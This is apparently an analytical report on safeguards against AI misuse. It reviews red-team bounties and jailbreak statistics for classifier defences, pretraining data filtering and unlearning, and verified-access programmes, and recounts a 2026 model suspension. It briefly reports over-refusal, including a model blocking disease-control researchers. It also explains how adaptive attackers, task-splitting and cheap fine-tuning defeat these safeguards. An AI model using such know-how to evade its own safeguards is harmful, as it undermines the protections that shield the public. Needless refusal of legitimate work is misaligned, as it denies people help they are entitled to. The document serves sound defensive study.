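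Exact control is therefore most realistic on computers that the developer or the defender runs. A developer could restrict an agent's network connections to approved addresses. A power company could require an operator to approve any command that opens a circuit breaker. Neither rule requires working out what the user intends, and the power company's rule would work equally well against an attacker who used an open-weight model or no AI at all.

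A monitor can't control an attacker who copies code from a conversation and runs it elsewhere, or a biologist who reads an answer and follows it in a laboratory. In these cases the developer has to judge the text, using filters whose reliability only testing can establish. Exact control is therefore more useful against cyber attacks than against biological ones, where the harmful actions happen where the developer can't see them.

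## Red-team tests of safeguards

Red-team results depend on who attacks, what access they have, how long they try, which harms they pursue and what counts as success. The same result, "no jailbreak found," can therefore reflect very different levels of protection.

### How a test is built

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's test of an early set of classifiers, one checking the attackers' requests and another checking the model's answers. Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, through the bug-bounty company HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their pay depended on how many they got.

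To score the answers, a language model listed the details that a useful reply to each question would contain. Language-model graders then counted how many of those details each answer included. A jailbreak counted as universal if it produced answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Sharma and colleagues chose this criterion with novices in mind. A novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one and needs help at almost every step, so only a jailbreak that works reliably across a whole subject would be much use to them. A trained biologist might need only two of the ten answers and could check both. This test would count a jailbreak that produced only those two as a failed attack, even though it gave the biologist all the help they needed.

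The results of a red-team test also depend on the testers' access. Testers who attack the finished product face every layer at once, as an outsider would. If the developer switches off the classifiers, testers can see whether the model itself still refuses, and so how much protection would remain if someone got past the classifiers. A developer needs both kinds of test to know whether the layers back each other up.

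### Why attackers who adapt find more

The quickest test replays a fixed list of old attacks, and the developer can repeat it after every update to see whether anything has got worse. But the developer has often trained the safeguard on attacks like these, so a high score may mean only that it blocks attacks similar to those in its training. The test also doesn't cover adaptive attackers, who look at what the safeguard blocked and change their next attempt accordingly.

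Anthropic's results show that a design that stops almost all recorded attacks can still have weaknesses that a person can find in less than a working week. After the bounty, Sharma and colleagues trained improved classifiers and tested them automatically on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The protected model refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Anthropic later paid people to attack a system of the same general design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each. The two systems weren't identical, so the comparison is rough.

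### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 bounty, nobody got all ten answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required roughly the same detail as an unprotected model, nobody got more than six. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic refers to "over 3,000" hours.

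One attacker appeared to succeed, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens of text after the classifier had flagged the answer as harmful. They did not count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker would still have obtained the text.

The prototype tested in the bounty also refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. A later version was more practical, increasing refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%, but Anthropic tested it only automatically. The study therefore did not show that one system could both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and be practical to run.

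The January 2026 successor came much closer. Cunningham and colleagues made three main changes. They had the classifier assess each answer together with the request that prompted it, because some answers look harmless on their own. They added a first stage that uses little compute, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse requests itself. They then replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the calculations the model already performs while writing its answer. Reusing those calculations means the probe adds almost no compute, and because they are internal to the model, the theorems about fast external filters don't apply to it.

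Human red-teamers attacked four versions of the system, this time with eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk" failure when a single attack produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk failures | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
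| Old design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk failure, which took its finder 30 hours. The final version is also more practical than the old design, but the improvement is smaller than the headline figures. The "40x" saving in computing is relative to the most expensive of the four versions, and the saving over the old design is about 29-fold. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 study, but their rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

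The evidence that the last version is harder to break than the old design is also weaker than it looks. At the old design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk failures, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer versions together provide better evidence, with eight failures in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. Both comparisons still treat every query as equally skilled, although a few talented people probably found most of the failures.

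The most important result, reported in a footnote, is that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found a universal jailbreak in the two-stage version. Bounty participants found none in more than half a million queries. Cunningham and colleagues add that the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, but a capable adversary would have both.

The study also offers rare evidence on defence in depth, which depends on the layers failing on different inputs. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. This suggests that a developer gains more from adding a different kind of safeguard than from adding another of the same kind. However, because the test used recorded exchanges,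 it didn't measure how well the combination would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

### How long an expert needs

Testers can also measure a safeguard by how long an expert takes to break it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. In both, testers found a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one, roughly 40 times as long.

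The two figures measure slightly different things. The expert found and applied an already public jailbreak for the older system, but had to invent one for the newer system. The seven hours therefore include the time needed to discover the jailbreak, and anyone who later obtained it would need far less time until the developer fixed the weakness. Two systems are also too few to show a trend, particularly as the institute doesn't say whether the same company built both.

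Seven hours is still less than a working day. The AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer, so the change probably matters a lot for the attackers Anthropic had in mind when it designed its classifiers. It would hardly delay an organised group that has already committed months to a project. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same results, Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team was working on better ones.

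The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of bounty work, but the institute's testers are professionals who build up techniques from one system to the next, while a bounty spreads its hours over people of very mixed ability. The 2025 bounty averaged about 12 hours per invited person (4,720 hours across 405 people). In the later test of the old design, the average universal jailbreak took more than twice that long.

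In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools become common, hours of expert labour will be a less useful measure of the resources an attack requires, and testers will also need to count computing power and queries. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve, and thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

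Developers may find it easier to fix jailbreaks than to prevent them. Davies proposed that they focus on making malicious access hard to keep, by finding each new jailbreak quickly and training the model to resist it. An attacker who needs months of help would then have to find several jailbreaks, one after another. No red-team test in this record measures how long a jailbreak keeps working after its discovery, although that may matter as much as how long it takes to find.

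### Claude Fable 5 and other models of 2026

Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an external bounty on the model's cyber safeguards produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations also failed to find one for long tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, despite having only a brief first period of testing.

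Anthropic defined a successful attack on Fable 5 more strictly than in the classifier studies. It described a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user work with the model as if the safeguards weren't there. A jailbreak that restored half the model's usefulness might have counted as a success against the 2025 classifiers but not against Fable 5.

Anthropic also used an automated attacker, which had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could go back and start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. Most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, but Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. In another test, an outside partner sent harmful cyber requests as single messages, some of them using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied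 with none. This test gives little evidence about how the model would handle new attacks. Within the month, the US government ordered the model's suspension because of a reported jailbreak.

This protection involved more blocking. Fable 5 passes requests that its classifiers flag to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than one session in 20. The January classifiers refused one request in 2,000. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a session contains many requests and an answer from a weaker model is better than none, but they give a rough idea of the increase. For the time being, Anthropic switched models on most requests about biology and chemistry.

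In tests in July, Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained information about biological weapons, according to Constantin (2026) in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The highest success rate was 88%. Cisco sells security products, including ones for AI systems, so it benefits when companies doubt the built-in safeguards.

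The Cisco result and the bounty results can both be accurate. Getting some information about biological weapons is much easier than getting detailed answers to every question on a list, and that information may not help an attacker much. The Cisco result does show that some safeguard failures don't require a capable attacker, since five turns of conversation take only a few minutes.

Results for the autumn 2026 models show that protection can also get worse between releases. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in one biology test. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that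 refused every request in the test.

Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the problem. Anyone who got past the classifiers would have faced almost no further safeguards, at least for that kind of request. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. That was enough time to find this fault, but not to imitate an attacker who works for months.

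OpenAI itself found a similar problem. It saw jailbreak resistance decline in both new models and then changed their boundary for high-risk requests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's safety document (Mowshowitz, 2026). A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, so each new model needs its own tests.

### Why safeguards fail against capable people

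An attacker can word the same request in almost endless ways. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> sequences of 20 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but the meaningful ones far outnumber any set of training examples. A classifier therefore has to generalise correctly from its examples to all the rest, and an attacker needs to find only one request that it misclassifies.

Disguising a request often makes the answer worse, which gives the defender some protection. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that had worked against the old classifiers and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under each. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. The test is multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the second attack left the model only slightly above that. But the gap between the two attacks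 suggests that others could reduce accuracy even less, and a patient attacker can look for those.

Dual-use requests limit how strict a filter can be, so subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend, as the AI Security Institute suggests. A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals in a few professions. An average rate of 0.05% would hardly affect someone who asks for recipes, but biologists may be refused more often because they ask about dangerous pathogens as part of their work. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

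Filters are usually weaker than the models they protect, because developers have to run them on all or much of the traffic. Anthropic built the second stage of its January classifiers from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to guard the larger Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model may understand a disguised request that the filter doesn't. For this reason the AI Security Institute warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if its defences haven't improved with it. This is the practical counterpart of the theorems on weak filters, though here developers can reduce the difference in ability by spending more.

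Safeguards that check one request at a time can miss a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts, as in the espionage campaign of 2025. The bounties were not designed to measure this. Participants had to extract answers to a set list of dangerous questions, but someone who collects the parts separately may never ask a dangerous question. A classifier could do very well in such a bounty and still miss most of a project an expert had carefully planned.

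Safeguards also protect against some harms better than others. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Across companies, recent models took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. The AI Security Institute found that, even within one category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Developers often build a monitor for one type of harm, so it does not protect against others.

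Greater capability alone doesn't make a model robust to attack. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. It attributes strong protection mainly to the effort and money a company puts into building and testing its defences. Companies can therefore improve protection by spending more on it, but the next highly capable model may be poorly protected if its developer doesn't.

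### What "none found" can support

If every attack in a test fails, the result puts an upper limit on how often attackers like the testers are likely to succeed. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every 333 hours, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. The Fable 5 bounty therefore does not rule out a rate that high by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, five equally skilled attackers working full time for two weeks (400 hours in total) would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one.

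The true rate may be far lower, but it could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that attackers are no better than the average tester and that every hour of testing is equally productive. A thousand people who each try for an hour will mostly repeat the same early ideas, while one person who works for a thousand hours learns from each failure and can build tools. The two-stage classifiers held up when many people made short attempts but failed against people whose efforts were more like those of the single persistent attacker.

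Testers and real attackers may also have different incentives. A state or a criminal group might value a jailbreak at much more than a $15,000 bounty, and a tester who found one could keep it secret. Anthropic designed, paid for and scored its own bounties, and language models did much of the marking, so errors in the checklists would affect the results. The company deserves some credit for publishing findings that weaken its case, and AISI's tests provide a partial outside check.

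"None found" also covers only the kind of jailbreak the testers were looking for. The attackers in 2025 extracted some harmful information without reaching the threshold for a universal jailbreak. If AI helps experts more than novices, this partial success matters more when the attackers are experts, who are also the most likely to succeed in the laboratory.

These tests better support the claim that attacks are conspicuous. Red-teamers sent about 53,000 queries for each high-risk failure in the old design and 198,000 for the only one in the final version. Bounty participants can send that many because nobody bans them for it. A real attacker who sent thousands of suspicious requests from one account would probably lose it long before finding a way through, and one who spread them over hundreds of accounts would have to create and disguise those accounts. But the best experts need far fewer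 attempts, and an attacker can develop a technique unobserved on an open-weight model before trying it on the protected one. The protection that detection adds therefore depends on how well jailbreaks transfer between models and how quickly the developer responds, neither of which is measured by a bounty without bans.

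## Removing or withholding the dangerous capability

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that a jailbreak can't extract it, or keep the model away from people who might misuse it. Either approach could come closer to making misuse impossible than filtering a capable model's answers does, as long as an attacker can't put the knowledge back or get access some other way.

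### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the text of a vast collection of documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing documents about risky biology before this stage in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some with unfiltered data.

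The filter first searched every document for terms common in papers on risky biology. The strictest version removed every document this search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept about half of them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing that training required.

The models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on one test of weapons-related biology. The filter worked less well on multiple-choice questions than a safeguard added after training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension, though they warn that discarding so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

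Filtering did best on tamper resistance, the amount of further training someone with the model's parameters needs to restore what the developer removed. The researchers trained their models further on papers about risky biology, and the filtered ones still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

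This is modest protection in absolute terms, since 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing the filter at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker's main difficulty would be finding suitable text. The fairly harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That might stop a novice, but a trained biologist would know much better what to look for.

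The filter failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the conversation. Filtered and unfiltered models then both did well on questions about risky biology. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made the models much worse at answering from such passages, but no defence in the study held up when the researchers both supplied documents and retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right document can read it without an AI model, so the model may give them little extra help. This argument is more convincing for looking up a fact than for a long project, where a model with a sound knowledge of general biology could help someone apply what they had read.

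### Stronger filters and cheap reversals

Researchers have since made filtering much more effective, at least in small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology, but the researchers saw no harm in more distant subjects. The model also learned to decline medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model, so a model doesn't need to understand a subject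 to refuse to discuss it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training, throughout pretraining, to make a model worse at medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model treated this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining to match an unfiltered model as one that had only been filtered. If the same factor applied to O'Brien and colleagues' models, which is a large assumption, reversing the safeguard would still cost less than $2,000 in computing, compared with the budget of up to $30,000 available to the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

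Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences and help biologists predict how a protein will behave. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at most others, and the difference grew with model size. But further training on the removed data restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Obtaining that data would add little to the cost, because most of it is public.

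The average loss in Maiwald and colleagues' study also overstates how broadly the filter worked. One virus family accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting viral sequences, mainly because the unfiltered model was already poor at predicting many of the others. But training a model on some families did not readily make it good at predicting families absent from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues see this as encouraging for controlling access to the most dangerous data, which Guerra also proposes.

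All these methods depend on someone recognising which material is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles. Even small errors can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from stray phrases in English documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that developers may do better to collect sensitive knowledge in one part of a model, where they can delete it, because this still works when some of the data is mislabelled.

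In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind by adding a small module for each sensitive subject before pretraining. Text about virology always updated the virology module and only sometimes the shared part of the model, so most of the specialised knowledge collected in the module. A developer could switch the module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else, or delete it before releasing the parameters. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on the subject, and one training run replaced five. However, Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing ability with only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues had used. They acknowledge that a more determined attacker should expect some success.

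### Why a trained model rarely forgets

Unlearning, or training a finished model to lose particular knowledge, would be far more convenient than starting again with filtered data, but later training has often undone it. In Roland and colleagues' comparison, a model that had gone through unlearning seemed to have lost its knowledge of the sensitive subjects, but brief retraining restored most of it. Rathi and Radford found that restoring medical ability after unlearning took about one-thirteenth as much text as restoring it after their strictest filtering.

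The usual explanation is that retraining changes when a model uses an ability without removing the ability. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who described the change as a thin "wrapper" around the original skill. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper, but would have to teach a filtered model the subject. This also explains why retraining can easily remove refusals, since refusal training leaves the knowledge in place.

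*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) deliberately keeps the hazardous knowledge that unlearning tries to remove. The model learns to give hazardous answers only when the developer's software places a special marker at the start of the reply, and to refuse otherwise. A user who types the marker into a request gets a refusal. The paper acknowledges that preserving the knowledge is risky if someone gets around this restriction. The method could help a company that runs its own model, but someone who has downloaded the model controls the software that writes the marker.

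### Giving the capability only to verified users

Anthropic has mostly restricted access to dangerous abilities instead of building models without them. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that build or defend important software, but not to the public. The first partners included Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Within about two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems.

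In June 2026 Anthropic offered the partners Mythos 5, the less restricted form of Fable 5. The arrangement continued in newer versions, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. Both names refer to one model, so only classifiers and refusals keep an ordinary Fable user from Mythos's abilities. A good enough jailbreak of Fable would unlock the abilities reserved for verified users. Restricting a version to vetted users therefore prevents misuse only as well as the public version's safeguards do, unless the developer removes the dangerous ability from the public version, as Roland and colleagues propose.

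The security programme has three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out as of October 2026.

| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Default user limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
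| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

Applicants prove their identity or register their business, and penetration-testing firms also need evidence such as accreditation, published work or a recent client reference. Even approved users may not use the models to destroy data on a large scale, cause physical damage or extort money. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar scheme for its models with strong cyber abilities.

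Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that credentials unlock categories of answers instead of a whole model. A developer would define categories such as advanced virology and publish the requirements for accessing each one. As the model began an answer, a classifier would identify the answer's category, and the system would check whether the user's verified credentials covered it. Everyday answers would need no check, and clearly harmful ones would stay blocked for everyone.

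Faking a laboratory's confirmation that someone works there is much harder than inventing a purpose for a request. The system would also make it harder to split a project into innocent-looking questions, because the user would need the credential for each answer in the restricted category. Basic questions would still get through, so the developer would have to decide where advanced virology begins. Wybitul offers no experiment to support the title's confident claim, and does not settle who should verify users, how to protect their privacy, or how to treat qualified people who don't belong to an institution.

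### False identities, insiders and stolen weights

Identity checks make access slower and more expensive for an attacker. A criminal can open an ordinary account with an email address, but would need to forge or borrow a business history to join the Red Team level. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that companies trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Checking a few hundred organisations in depth is much more practical than checking millions of customers, so a restricted programme can set a higher standard of proof. That standard becomes harder to maintain with every expansion, and Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

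An attacker can also use an honest customer's access, as the French-speaking activist did with stolen keys. Members of Anthropic's programme must replace their access keys at least every seven days, which would have shortened that month-long campaign. On 15 December 2026 the company will stop accepting long-lived keys at the Defense level as well. For some other precautions, such as background checks on staff, it relies on the organisation's own word.

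Identity checks can't stop an insider who is who they claim to be. If 200 organisations each gave 75 people access, 15,000 people would have it, and one malicious or careless person among them might be enough to cause harm. User limits reduce that number, and logs may reveal misuse afterwards, which is why Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data. However, some customers with an exemption can use the programme without retention until its new monitoring system is ready, so Anthropic might have nothing to review if one of their employees misused it. Credentials also don't reveal intent, which was the difficulty with the toxin researchers in Anthropic's biology cases.

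Theft of the model's weights (its parameters) would be worse than theft of an account. The developer can close an account within minutes, but a thief who has copied the weights can run the model privately for as long as they like, without the classifiers, which remain on the developer's computers. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so stealing either would have the same result.

Approved users can also leak weights if they receive them. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. Anthropic avoids this danger by letting its partners use Mythos without giving them a copy. The weights could still leak through Anthropic's own staff or computers, and a state programme is probably the attacker most able to exploit those routes.

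Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data offers some protection if a model is stolen, because the thief would still have to rebuild the missing ability. Doing so would be a minor inconvenience for a state with its own biologists and computers. Removable modules would help only if the developer stored them separately from the model and the thief failed to get both the model and the modules.

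### What open-weight models do to the lifetime of protection

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, which an attacker would otherwise have to steal. Users can switch off the filters and train away the refusals, and the developer can't recall copies after discovering a problem. Open release has real benefits, including independent research and less concentration of power, and several of the studies above relied on open models. But Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, say that robustly safeguarding such models is an unsolved problem.

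Any limit on a closed model therefore works only until an open one can do the same work. O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates from 2024 that open models trailed closed ones by six to twelve months. Maiwald and colleagues put the gap at "a few months", and AISI estimates four to six. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. That period began this December and ends in June 2027. Anthropic benefits if customers and governments believe its rivals are less careful, but its forecast fits the independent estimates.

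A delay of several months can be very useful in cyber security. Glasswing's partners can find and repair flaws before attackers have comparable tools, and the repairs remain useful after the delay ends. According to Anthropic, it now takes longer to check, report and fix flaws than to find them. The 10,000 discoveries therefore show how much the partners could gain from the delay, but the number of completed repairs would better show what they have gained so far.

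The same delay is worth less in biology, where defenders can't send out a software update overnight. RAND's analysts expected the hardest of their recommended defences to take more than four years to build, and keeping a dangerous biological ability out of open models for one year would cover only a fraction of that time. There is still a good case for filtering open models, even though people can reverse it, because those who lack the skill or data to do so would have to wait longer. Filtering would have little effect on a capable adversary, who could reverse it for less than $100 or use another developer's unfiltered model.

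### Can a model work out what it never learned?

A model might also rebuild missing knowledge by reasoning from what remains. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but the strongest ones did better than specialised protein models by reasoning from general biology. This shows that removing examples of a specific task may not remove the ability to do it. However, the models' training data may have included plenty of relevant virology, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on filtered data could do the same.

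Maiwald and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind. They gave a filtered model further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, all of which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of the gap in performance on viral proteins between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one. On a separate set of tests, it closed only 33%, and an unfiltered model that received the same training stayed well ahead. General biological knowledge can therefore replace part of what a filter removes, but in this case not all of it.

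Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering had more effect on larger models, because larger unfiltered models learned more from the data that filtering removes. If that trend continued, filtering would be most effective in the largest models. But the models in these studies had at most 5 billion parameters and could do little of the long, step-by-step reasoning that leading models do. The studies also mostly measured how well the models predicted text or protein sequences. None tested whether a highly capable reasoning model could work out a missing step when it had hours to think and access to the internet. Until someone tests this, a developer can't assume that a leading model lacks knowledge of a subject just because its training data left it out.

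Cyber skill is even harder to leave out. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's performance to general coding and reasoning, not to training designed for cyber work. Writing good code requires understanding how code can fail, and much of that understanding also helps an attacker. Roland and colleagues did separate cyber security into its own module, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject. Switching off that module might remove some knowledge of those papers but leave the model good at programming, and so still useful to an attacker.

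For this reason, developers restrict the use of cyber skills instead of trying to remove them. For example, users can ask Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, but requests to develop exploits go to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this and other changes to reduce interruptions from its cyber safeguards by about 60% for users of its programming tool. The underlying model can still do both tasks, so this restriction again depends on classifiers that a skilled attacker may get past.

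### What legitimate researchers lose

Withholding an ability also takes it away from people who would use it well. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers do parts of drug design about ten times faster. Even if the speedup is smaller, scientists without access may be losing a valuable tool. By Fable 5.1, Anthropic had reduced mistaken blocks on basic biology and medical questions by 85%, but the model still passed life-science research to a weaker model. The programme for life scientists had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States.

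Verification tends to favour large institutions. An independent security researcher can join Anthropic's programme only at the Defense level, however skilled they are. To reach the Red Team level, a small testing firm without formal accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and have two certified testers. Decisions at that level were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Criminals can avoid these checks by using an open-weight model, which requires no approval.

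A model that has never learned virology because its training data was filtered can't help a vaccine laboratory any more than it can help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest taking advantage of filtered models' ability to use information supplied in the conversation. A company could run a filtered model for everyone and give it access to a restricted library of the missing material when trusted scientists use it. The developer would have to control both the model and the library, and the library could restore only knowledge that someone has written down.

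## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the government had never used export controls to halt access to an AI model in wide public use. Officials and the company had about a day to decide how much one jailbreak mattered, and no agreed way to measure it.

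### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after an executive order set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies on releasing advanced models. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the release of unsafe frontier models should be "blocked or reversed", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

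On Thursday evening Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had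 no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

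### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. After reading it, she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code at first, but it found and repaired flaws when the researchers made the kind of request defenders make every day. She concluded that the researchers had not really bypassed a safeguard.

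Anthropic's statement on the day of the order mentioned only the discovery of a few known, minor flaws. The company later added that in one case the model had produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

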